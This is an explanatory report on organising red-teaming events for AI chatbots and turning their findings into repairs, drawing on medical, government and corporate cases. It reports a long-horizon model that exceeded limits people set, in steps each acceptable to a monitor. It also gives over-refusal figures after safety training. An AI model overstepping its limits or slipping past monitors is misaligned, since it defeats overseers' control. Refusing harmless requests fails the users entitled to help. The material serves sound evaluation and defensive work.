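All these figures also assume that the prompts are a random sample of what customers will type, which isn't true of an attack hackathon. Attackers' success rate is usually much higher than the failure rate in everyday use, so multiplying it by the number of daily customers would give an alarming but meaningless number. Attackers may also never write the kind of prompt that fails in ordinary use, such as a long, muddled complaint with three booking numbers. A clean result from attackers therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary customers.

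A promptathon with realistic tasks comes closer, and a company can correct for some of the remaining difference. Suppose half of the travel company's prompts were about refunds, because employees expected the chatbot to be weak there. Of those prompts, 12% failed, compared with 2.8% of the others. In pilot data, only 5% of real customers ask about refunds. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2.8%, or about 3.3%, less than half of the 7.4% in the log. This corrects for the mix of topics, but employees still write differently from customers.

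Many attack events are not designed to measure a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often works as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen but not how often. One confirmed leak of a customer's record is worth acting on even if nobody can estimate the frequency of such leaks.

### Estimating the failures nobody saw

The reviewers have 42 types of failure and want to know how many more there are. Software testers have borrowed two methods for this from ecologists, who use them to estimate how many animals they have not seen.

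The first is capture-recapture. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. At the travel company, the London group found 30 types and the Manchester group found 24, with 12 in common. Manchester therefore found 12 of London's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of everything there was to find, its 24 types are 40% of the total, which must be 60:

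estimated total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two groups together saw 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 types, so about 18 remain unseen.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method requires a record of which types each group found alone and which both found. A company loses this information if it merges the two lists too early. It also loses it if the groups exchange tips, because the overlap then reflects how well people communicate.

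Testers have used capture-recapture on software documents since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts this history and applies the same idea to links between mathematical proofs. Eick's group studied 13 real reviews, but nobody knew how many defects the documents contained. Briand and colleagues later put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four documents to compare the estimates with the true counts.

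A company could copy Briand's approach by planting known faults in the test version, such as an out-of-date baggage rule in the documents the chatbot uses. If participants find only three of ten planted faults, they have probably missed many unplanted ones too.

The same paper gives Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count:

(30 + 1) × (24 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 58.6

The two results are close, but both are uncertain. The standard error, by the usual formula, is about 8.4 types, so even if every assumption holds, the 95% range is roughly 42 to 75. The company may have found nearly all the types or only a little over half. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for useful estimates from inspections. An organiser could therefore divide the 81 employees into four or more groups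 at no extra cost and use an estimator designed for several lists.

#### The chance that the next report is new

The second method estimates the chance that the next report will be of a new type. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought it into software testing together with other tools from ecology. He worked with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with automatically generated inputs, and treated each kind of behaviour as a species. His main idea is that rare species already seen contain most of the information about species nobody has seen. If a survey keeps turning up birds that appear only once, there are probably many more to come. The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number:

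chance that the next observation is new = types seen exactly once / total observations

In one of Böhme's tests, a fuzzer ran on an image-processing program for a day and generated about 125 million inputs. Only 95 paths through the program had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was less than one in a million.

At the travel company, 30 of the 42 types appear on only one group's list, and the two lists have 54 entries in total, which gives 30/54, or about 56%. This figure is too high as an estimate of the chance that a fresh report will reveal a new type. Duplicates had already been removed from each list, so an entry can only match something on the other list, and the 56% is the chance that a type found by one group is new to the other. A fresh report has to be new to both groups. Capture-recapture suggests that the chance of this is lower, at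 18 of 60 types, or 30%, if all types are equally easy to find.

To use Good-Turing properly, the company has to count how often each type occurs among the 144 individual failures. If 15 types occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next confirmed failure is of a new type is 15/144, or about 10%. This is lower than 30% because unseen types tend to be rare, so they can be a large share of the types but a small share of the failures.

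Events are much smaller than Böhme's tests, so their estimates are rougher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error limit for Good-Turing that holds 95% of the time, however common or rare each failure is. The limit is about 71 percentage points either way for 54 reports, which rules out almost no values, and 43 points for 144 reports. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 reports. The actual error will usually be smaller than this worst case, but a company shouldn't report an estimate of 10% as if it were precise.

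#### Why some failures are harder to find

Both methods are less reliable when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose the chatbot has 160 types of failure, of which 20 are obvious and 140 are obscure. London finds 16 obvious and 14 obscure types, and Manchester finds 14 obvious and 10 obscure ones. By chance, they should share about 11 of the obvious types (16 × 14 / 20) and one of the obscure ones (14 × 10 / 140). That makes 30 types, 24 types and 12 in common, as before, so the formula still gives 60, which is 100 too few.

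Groups tend to find the same obvious failures, and this overlap makes the formula underestimate how many failures remain. More elaborate estimators partly correct for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which estimates how many bugs remain in software after large numbers of outside testers have tried it, distinguishes models by whether they assume that bugs are equally easy to detect and that testers are equally able. But estimators are of little use for a type of failure so obscure that neither group had a real chance of finding it.

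Other mistakes push the estimate up. If London mostly tested privacy and Manchester mostly tested refunds, they would share few types however thoroughly they had searched. Splitting failures too finely also raises the estimate. If reviewers decided that three of the 12 shared types were different failures in the two cities, the overlap would fall to nine and the estimate would rise from 60 to 80. In fuzzing, software decides whether two results are the same, but here a person has to decide, preferably one who doesn't know which group each report came from.

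Böhme also warns that his estimates apply only to inputs that the same fuzzer could generate. Similarly, an estimate based on employees' reports covers only what the same kind of employees could find with the same briefing and the same amount of time. If nobody at the travel company speaks Polish, neither method will count the failures that only Polish customers would meet. Provided that the groups had the same briefing and the reviewers matched reports carefully, the company can treat 60 as a probable minimum for what its own employees could find, and it should expect customers to find more.

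## Which risks these events find and which they miss

A company can estimate that 18 types of failure remain unseen without knowing how serious they are. The best way to find out would be to compare what employees found before a release with what customers ran into afterwards, but no company appears to have published such a comparison. The evidence is therefore indirect, and the best measurements come from models that the public could already use.

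### Stanford's test of ChatGPT in medicine

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at Stanford University where 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals looked for faults in ChatGPT. Each table had at least one clinical expert and one computing expert. The organisers supplied invented patient notes and asked for difficult prompts that a doctor might write. They ruled out hostile instructions that nobody would give in real medical care, so the event was closer to a search for benign misuse than to an attack.

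Experts among the participants first graded the answers for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Six medical students with access to a medical library then checked the answers. Two of them read each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

The organisers put all 376 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and, in September 2024, to the newer GPT-4o. Reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. Some answers had more than one kind of fault.

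| Version | Inappropriate answers | Factual errors | Bias | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 (26%) | 56 | 30 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 62 (16%) | 27 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 (18%) | 32 | 22 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (20%) | 41 | 29 | 14 | 4 |
| All | 303 (20%) | 156 | 101 | 71 | 31 |

The rates are a poor guide to current products. All four model versions are old, the testers were outsiders working on released models, and they deliberately chose hard prompts. The mix of faults is more useful because it shows what clinicians and engineers can find when they test models together on realistic tasks.

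Chang and colleagues draw attention to 81 prompts, 21.5% of the total, that GPT-3.5 answered acceptably and at least one newer version did not. They conclude that models need testing before each deployment. That is sound advice, but the figure is weak evidence that newer versions had become worse at anything. The study scored only one answer to each prompt from each version, so a prompt that fails now and then could pass on GPT-3.5 and fail later by luck. It also had three newer versions on which to fail. If every prompt had the same one-in-five chance of failing on every version, about 39% of prompts would fit the description, with no difference at all between the versions:

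0.8 × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.39

About as many prompts changed for the better. GPT-3.5 failed on 97 prompts, and at least one newer version gave an acceptable answer to 85 of them. The 12 that failed on every version are a firmer result. If failures had been spread randomly across prompts, we would expect fewer than one to fail all four times, so most of the 12 probably expose lasting weaknesses. Someone would have to run each of the 81 perhaps 20 times on each version to learn whether it was a real step backwards.

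### What comes to light, by type of risk

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely an event is to find each type of risk, assuming it lasts a few hours and the participants are ordinary employees. The judgements are based on the evidence in the rest of this section, and nobody has measured these chances directly.

| Risk | Chance that a short event finds it | What improves the chance |
|---|---|---|
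| Visible errors | Good | Realistic tasks, with a source to check answers against |
| Bias | Good for open stereotypes, poor for unequal treatment | Pairs of prompts that differ only in the person described |
| Privacy slips | Fair | Tasks in which someone passes information on |
| Harm specific to the product | Good if people test the finished product | Testers who know its users |
| Rare failures | Poor | Automated repetition |
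| Harm that builds up over time | Very poor | Weeks of monitored use |
| Dangers needing specialist knowledge | Poor without specialists | Specialists among the reviewers |

People find factual errors most readily when the evidence is in front of them. One of Stanford's invented notes listed a caesarean section, but the model's answer included the claim that the patient had never been pregnant. Anyone comparing the two could notice the error. Another answer cited three real journal articles for its advice, but a reviewer who looked them up found that none supported it. Chang and colleagues report that inappropriate answers tended to be subtle and slow to verify. Reviewers with only an afternoon will catch the contradiction about the pregnancy but may well miss that the articles don't support the advice.

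Counting errors can also direct attention to the wrong task. Treatment plans had the lowest share of inappropriate answers, at 16%, compared with 24% for fact-checking. But the reviewers marked 33 of the 448 treatment answers (7.4%) as potentially harmful to patients, about four times the rate for fact-checking (5 of 280, or 1.8%).

Stanford's participants, like Salesforce's staff, found bias by comparing pairs of answers. They sent the same prompt again with only the patient's race, gender or name changed. For a patient who had fallen, the model's plan included pain relief when the patient was White but not when the patient was Black.

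A single pair can mislead, though, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's permanent red team dealt with this when testing an image generator. The team wrote prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, then generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong lean towards one gender but too few to establish a slight one, because a generator with no lean could easily produce anything from 18 to 32 women in 50 pictures.

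Privacy faults were the least common kind at Stanford, and nearly half of them came from one task, writing to patients and other people. When asked, the models said that a patient's details should not be left in a public place, but they would still draft a letter containing a diagnosis for someone to leave in an office lobby. A short event can find such faults if its tasks involve sending information to somebody, but not if participants only ask the model what the privacy rules are. The public version of ChatGPT had no connection to a hospital's records, so the Stanford event could not show whether a product with that connection would reveal one patient's data to another.

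#### Harm that depends on the product

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its members are specialists, so their experience is only indirect evidence about what other employees would find. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm a product could do in its intended use and work backwards. The same model might help someone write a story or summarise patients' records, and a wrong detail matters far more in the summary.

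They also warn against testing only the model. In one video-processing application, the team found an outdated software component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. A hundred employees typing into a chat window would probably never have found this weakness, because it had nothing to do with what the model wrote. An attack hackathon can cover such faults only if the organisers invite security specialists and let them examine the whole application.

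People still have an advantage over a fixed benchmark when a model can do something new. Microsoft's team examined whether a more persuasive model could be used for automated scams, a danger that older test sets did not measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that most safety research assumes a hostile user and overlooks accidents, although harmful output is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it. Organisers who mainly want attacks therefore still have a reason to reserve part of an event for ordinary tasks.

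Public exercises can also test for harm in a particular setting. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Humane Intelligence ran in autumn 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It enrolled 457 US residents, who tested a meal planner for harmful food advice, a travel adviser for factual errors and a film guide for spoilers. A general list of AI risks would leave out spoilers, which are harmless in most chatbots but count as a failure in a product designed to avoid them.

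The 30 highest scorers were then eligible for a second exercise, held at a security conference that October. Two teams tested office software and other applications from four owners, using six risk categories from NIST's guidance. They also had to judge whether the categories were useful to testers. Organizers of an internal event can easily add this question, because participants quickly discover which categories they can't tell apart. Selecting high scorers has a drawback for a company that wants to find benign misuse, since the people best at making a system fail may be the least like its customers.

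Kennedy and colleagues use these events, along with Singapore's 2024 event on stereotypes, to argue that in-house testing alone is inadequate. They say that in-house testers may know too much about the product to judge it blind, that developers favour their own definitions of harm over those users would choose, and that the teams lack variety. These criticisms are reasonable, and a company can address some of them by inviting staff from departments that didn't work on the product. But the paper argues for using outsiders without counting the failures that the public found and employees had missed, and several of its authors work for organisations that ran the events.

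#### Dangers that need specialist knowledge

At Stanford, participants with medical backgrounds supplied the ethically difficult cases, while the technical participants knew how to probe the limits of a model. Seating them together helped with writing prompts, but recognising a dangerous answer still depended on medical knowledge. In one case the model said that a normal heart trace ruled out one type of heart attack. A reviewer pointed out that the warning signs can take hours to appear, so an early normal trace can be misleading. An engineer would probably have missed the error. Chang and colleagues list the lack of clinical ethicists among the reviewers as a limitation.

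Events that use automatic judges still need experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could identify hate speech and explicit sexual content quite well, but were less reliable on medicine, computer security and dangerous materials. Several times, the team brought in specialists to judge answers that neither it nor a model could assess. For the most dangerous subjects, such as weapons, a small vetted group is therefore better than an open hackathon.

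Finding risks in other languages takes similar expertise. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Models have plenty of written text to learn from in all three, so the result gives little assurance to a company whose customers speak a less common language.

### People compared with automated testers

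A few dozen people can't write enough prompts in an afternoon to have much chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Software can write enough, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use it to cover more types of attack and to estimate how often a known failure recurs. Whether software also finds more failures than people do depends on what testers are looking for.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free public platform developed by the company Dreadnode. Over 400 days, users could choose among 30 security challenges, each with a goal that the site could verify. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The rate was 76.9% for fully automated work and 63.1% for a mixture.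 Automation did best when a challenge called for a systematic search. On some challenges that depended more on creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write attack software may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also started with a rule that counted any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so people who tried a challenge briefly and gave up lowered the manual success rate. They counted mixed approaches as automated, even where a person might have found the weak spot by hand and used software only to finish the attack.

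Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. On a set of security tests, its attacks succeeded substantially more often than the original ones written by people, though the paper cautions that this does not make it universally better than human testers. Neither comparison covers the faults that mattered most at Stanford. Software can detect success in a contest with a definite goal, but at Stanford somebody had to notice that a plausible medical answer was wrong.

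*Beyond Automation* (2026) compares 20 testers who could use a language model with 20 matched testers who could not. They were looking for security holes in ordinary software, not in an AI product. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI found more flaws and got a higher score. Together the groups found 120 different flaws. The group with AI found 104 of them, and the group without AI found 62. But the group without AI found 16 flaws that the other group missed, and 11 of those were rated high or critical. The highest individual score also came from a tester without AI.

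Some of the 16 may be due to chance, because any two groups of testers will find partly different things. Even so, a company that had replaced its unaided testers would have missed about one flaw in eight. It makes sense for people to look for new kinds of failure and for software to repeat and vary what they find. Software also misses some of the harms that people overlook, because a person usually writes its instructions, and those instructions limit which harms a test can reveal, as Feffer and colleagues point out.

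### GOV.UK Chat, from colleagues to the public

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, allows a rare comparison between colleagues and real users as testers. Its developer, GDS, began with short phases in 2023, described in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The first three were internal and included an exercise in which staff from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. A dozen users then tried it, and after positive results GDS invited 1,000 more. Larger pilots followed, and the chatbot is now open to users of the government's phone app.

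| Stage | Who took part | What GDS learned |
|---|---|---|
| Internal phases, 2023 | Colleagues and expert assessors | Some ways to make the chatbot misbehave, and which components worked best |
| First user test, 2023 | A dozen users | Results good enough to expand the test |
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited users | Accuracy too low, misplaced trust, trouble with long pages and unclear questions |
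| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 users with 23,838 questions | Some questions went unanswered because of how people had phrased them |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 users with 2,670 questions | Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users wanted them faster |
| Quiet launch, March to May 2026 | Over 7,800 users with more than 15,000 questions | Performance matched the latest pilot |

In reply to a reader's question, GDS's lead data scientist wrote that the model had proved "quite robust" against deliberate attempts to break it during the internal exercise, and that the team had built safeguards against the exploits colleagues found. Experts also scored the accuracy of answers during these phases.

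The private pilot showed how people used the chatbot when they wanted an answer. Nearly 70% of the 157 people who completed a survey found its responses useful, but experts who checked a sample concluded that they weren't accurate enough for the site. The chatbot occasionally invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the warnings about errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Colleagues trying to break a prototype were unlikely to discover the effect of that trust, since they knew the chatbot was experimental.

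The dozen earlier users might have revealed the problem with trust, but a misunderstanding that affects one person in 20 has slightly less than an even chance of appearing in a group that small. A company could look for such misunderstandings by giving employees from other departments an answer that contains a mistake and asking what they would do next.

GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that red teaming continued throughout development but that the team could not rule out every inappropriate response. Later figures show that this testing covered only a small part of real use. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), also from GDS, counts 508 attempts by users to get round the safeguards during the web and app pilots, or about 2% of all questions if each attempt was one question. GDS says that its guardrails stopped all 508. The safeguards it built after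 red teaming may have helped, but the count can include only attempts that a person or system recognised. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the responsible department's official record of the system, reports that outside assessments found the chatbot resilient overall but concluded that nobody could guarantee it would resist every attempt.

The other 98% of questions exposed more ordinary problems. In the web pilot, the chatbot left some questions within its scope unanswered because they were phrased in a way it couldn't answer with confidence. GDS then had it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. Its accuracy, as scored by GDS, rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The product changed a lot between stages, including a move from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, so differences between stages don't come only from who was testing.

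After the quiet launch in March 2026, GDS officially announced the chatbot on 14 May in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Outside specialists at the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested it on common tax questions that month and published the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return. But it also said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, when it can. It told a pensioner that they did not have to repay a heating payment and only later in the answer advised them to check their total income, so someone who read only the first line could have been misled.

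LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but cautioned that its sample was small. GDS had already worked with experts from the tax authority, but this did not prevent the errors. A few tax advisers with a list of everyday questions found them quickly, and a company could arrange the same test before release in an afternoon.

Outsiders also ran into refusals. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked how to reduce inheritance tax and got no direct answer in three attempts. GDS designed the chatbot not to give advice, so this may be intended. Organisers need people testing both as attackers and as customers to notice that the same refusal can be a success for the guardrails and a failure of the product.

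In August 2026 GDS still called the chatbot experimental. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that users found it more capable than they expected a government chatbot to be, and that the team was working on helping people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI. These people seldom attend AI events, which is one reason their difficulties are found late.

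### A failure that took longer than an event

Some failures depend more on how long the system runs than on who tests it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of staff and monitored its use. While pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes went beyond the limits people had set. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests from what had happened.

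Those earlier tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they met an obstacle, while this one kept trying. Each of its steps could look acceptable to a monitor examining it alone, and the problem became clear only from the whole sequence. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, which testers can't see in a short conversation.

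OpenAI then trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious breach of the safeguards over the next several weeks. However, the replays did not reproduce the original situations exactly, and several weeks is a short time to look for a failure that ordinary testing had already missed.

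This case concerns stored tests and internal use, and OpenAI doesn't report holding a hackathon on the model, so nobody knows what one would have found. A two-hour event would have had little chance of finding the problem unless the organisers had planned for long tasks. People usually test by typing a message, reading the reply and typing another, and a model that works alone for a day gives them almost nothing to react to. The harm Microsoft's team looked for in its tests with distressed users is also hard to find this way, because testers can act out one difficult conversation but not the effect of returning to the same chatbot every night for months.

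Organisers can partly get round this by starting several long tasks a week before the event, in a closed test environment with invented data. Participants could then spend the event reading the records and marking where each task first went wrong. Employees who know the work are well suited to this because they can tell when a colleague would have asked before taking a step, even if the step breaks no written rule.

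## How findings become fixes and repeat tests

Suppose the travel company's reviewers have confirmed that its chatbot promises refunds the company doesn't offer. Someone now has to reproduce the failure, take charge of it, find the cause, choose a fix, test the repaired chatbot and store the test for later versions. Many findings never get through all these steps. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, write that red teaming is often an isolated, occasional exercise whose results rarely end up in a lasting test set. The five practitioners they interviewed often kept their test cases as a list in a shared document. In one team, three developers typed in about 100 queries over an hour or two and settled on the system message if the answers looked good.

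### Reports that developers can use

*To Err is AI* describes a 2024 DEF CON event where a report on the OLMo model had to include prompts, outputs and an argument that the model had departed from its published description. For the refund fault, a usable report would include the whole conversation, the refund rule the model contradicted, and how often the failure occurred when someone repeated the prompt.

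One participant noticed that OLMo's description seemed to cover legal advice. The model gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. The judges then changed the description to rule out legal advice, but they did not change the model itself.

The judges were overloaded partly because the organisers had planned the event in three months, combined four existing software tools and given participants little direction. There was no report template, so the judges had to explain to participants one by one what a good report looked like. *To Err is AI* recommends a template and a public list of accepted reports, which would also reduce duplicates. The most useful missing tool, according to the paper, was a way for participants to label each output themselves, for example as safe or unsafe.

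The personal explanations helped. A security engineer who was frustrated when the judges rejected single prompts learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and eventually earned $2,350 of the $7,400 paid out.

### Owners and causes

Each finding needs an owner with the time and authority to fix it. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to address them. The division was less clear among the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters*, where red teamers often had to propose fixes too. Their employers also encouraged them to look for new faults rather than test known ones thoroughly. Such a team may not have anyone assigned to retesting. The travel company could make a developer responsible for the refund fault, ask a customer-service manager to confirm the right answer, and have someone who didn't write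 the fix retest it.

The owner then looks for the cause. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* divides a product into the software that writes prompts and fetches documents, the guardrails, and the surrounding application. The travel chatbot may have fetched an old refund policy, misread the current one or invented a rule. The owner can check which document the chatbot fetched, then supply the correct policy and run the prompt again. If the false promise disappears, the document search is probably at fault.

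A wrong diagnosis can lead to an expensive repair that leaves the cause in place. The panel judging reports at DEF CON found that OLMo's guardrail was more permissive than expected. When the guardrail detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still answer. Retraining the guardrail to detect more requests wouldn't have fixed that. GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, left some questions unanswered because the relevant web page was too long. UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK* describes how the team started work on splitting pages into smaller pieces without losing important context.

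Precise reports also make repairs safer. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that when a report pointed to a specific location in AI-written code, repairs tended to stay small and the rest of the program kept working. Vague reports led to changes across many files, and later rounds had to undo the side effects. The study concerns code, but a report that a chatbot is "unreliable about money" could easily lead to similarly sprawling repairs.

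### Remedies and their costs

The travel company has several ways to deal with the false promises:

| Remedy | What the company could do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Train the model on correct refund answers | Slow, and may change unrelated answers |
| Changed system instructions | Tell the model to promise only refunds listed in the policy | The model may ignore them |
| Guardrail | Check each answer for promises of money | Delay and wrongly blocked answers |
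| Narrower feature or permissions | Link to the policy instead of answering, or remove access to payments | The chatbot does less |
| Human review | Have an employee approve refund answers | Staff time and waiting |
| Warning | Tell customers that answers can be wrong | Many customers will ignore it |

Changing the instructions is usually the quickest option, and most of Lee and Kahng's interviewees preferred it to further training. One team chose it over a separate filter because the filter would have slowed the product. But a correct instruction doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested repairs to the written instructions that AI agents follow, and failures fell from 13 to 3 of 30 runs. In one of the remaining failures, the model skipped a warning that the new instructions required. In the other two, the new rule was in a troubleshooting section that the agents never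 reached.

Restricting permissions is more dependable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A chatbot without access to the payment system can't issue a refund, whatever a customer types, though it can still tell the customer they'll get one. Microsoft's team saw a similar repair to the video-processing application. Its developers updated the old component and also isolated it from the network, which would limit the damage from another fault in it.

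Guardrails take time to run and to develop. The Government Digital Service is considering showing users the start of a GOV.UK Chat answer before the chatbot finishes writing it. Users liked this in tests, but the team would have to redesign some guardrails. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the strongest safeguards it tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, so a filter written the week before launch will probably offer limited protection.

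Further training can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that when safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, the model also learns to associate refusal with harmless features of those requests. It may then refuse to explain how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program (the example is from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). In *UpSafe°C* (2025), standard safety training raised a model's outright refusal rate on difficult but harmless prompts from 26% to 40%, and on a second set of prompts from 3% to 12%.

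Human review suits rare, serious cases. If the travel chatbot had 400 refund conversations a day and an employee took three minutes to check each one, the checks would take 20 hours of staff time a day. A warning costs almost nothing, but it's best used alongside another remedy because some GOV.UK Chat users dismissed the warnings they saw.

### Salesforce's internal bug bounty

Salesforce took employees' findings through several of these steps. In *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, Cha, Lugo and Tan describe an internal bug bounty on Agentforce for Developers, an AI tool that helps programmers write code for Salesforce's platform. An engineer who works on product vulnerabilities won the cash prize for the report that scored highest on a rubric covering bias, safety and privacy.

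Some reports covered how the tool might use customers' gender when writing code to predict purchases. Such a fault can do more damage than one bad chatbot answer, because a programmer may build the code into an application that sorts thousands of customers.

The responsible-AI team then looked for risks that the reports hadn't covered well. It wrote its own adversarial prompts for six broad areas: truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics. It then worked with the product's developers and Salesforce's AI researchers to draw up narrower criteria for this tool, including toxicity, leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups, and wrote prompts for those too. Salesforce used what it learned to refine the system and its guardrails. Starting with the employees' open search was sensible because it could reveal unexpected faults, and the later tests could cover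 what it missed.

In September 2024, Cha and colleagues reported that the new guardrails reduced problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%. They don't give the starting rate or the number of test prompts. The 90% could be a fall from 10 bad outputs to 1 or from 1,000 to 100, and the first would be much weaker evidence. The reduction followed both the bounty and the staff's later testing, so it's impossible to tell how much the employees' reports contributed.

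The account also doesn't say whether the tool started refusing legitimate requests. A filter that blocked all code mentioning gender would remove the reported fault, but it would also stop a clinic's programmer from using the tool to write code that invites women for cervical screening. Salesforce's *Voluntary AI Commitments* reports that red teaming contributed to a smaller gain in another product, a 35% reduction in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from a marketing feature.

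### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

A repair can introduce new faults, so some developers alternate between attacking and repairing. Microsoft did this in 2024 with its Phi-3 language models and called it a "break-fix" cycle. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe five stages:

1. Developers collect or write examples of safe behaviour.
2. They train the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones.
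3. They run benchmarks and choose versions for the red team.
4. The red team, which works independently of the developers, attacks those versions.
5. The benchmark and red-team results show what the next round of training should address.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average when tested with prompts the red team had used. The developers wrote some of their training examples in response to the red team's reports, so the test may have favoured the repaired models. The paper doesn't say whether any of the test prompts were kept out of training.

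The paper also compares how often models refused 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones from a public test set:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Meta's Llama 3, 8B version | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused almost nothing, so its low refusal rate on safe prompts doesn't show that it could tell them from harmful ones. Llama 3 is a better comparison. It refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only about a fifth as many of the safe ones, which suggests that the Phi-3 models could have refused fewer safe prompts without becoming less safe.

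Microsoft continued the practice with its next model. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), a two-week red-team exercise found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with further rounds of training.

GOV.UK Chat is a more recent example of repeated testing and repair. DSIT reports that the developers strengthened its guardrails before the November 2024 pilot. By 2026, GDS was also monitoring live use automatically to flag possible problems for staff to check. The team also reads conversation logs and failure cases to decide what to improve next.

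Software can also run this cycle. *ARES* (2026) attacked a system, repaired it and attacked it again, and the rate at which it found weaknesses fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous, and according to the paper, trying to remove them all usually makes a model refuse far more legitimate requests. The second attack used the same automated method as the first, so people might still find weaknesses it missed.

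### Two ways a repair can mislead

Developers may block only the prompts in the report, leaving the fault in place for anyone who words the request differently. Ordinary software has the same problem. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI agent attacked repaired programs, each of which had already passed the test that exposed the original weakness. In 41 of 101 runs, it found another way to exploit that weakness.

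A repair can also work too broadly and block legitimate requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for both problems. It uses 400 cases in which one of eight openly available models had given harmful help. For each case, a language model wrote 19 close variants of the harmful request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five with some of the same words. If the repair is good, the repaired model refuses the original request and its variants but still answers the harmless prompts.

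The researchers tried four repair methods on four of the models, using 50 failures for each model. The methods adjust a model's internal signals while it is running and don't require retraining. Three of the 16 results show how widely the side effects varied:

| Model and repair method | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts answered, before and after | Change in general knowledge score |
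|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.1 points |
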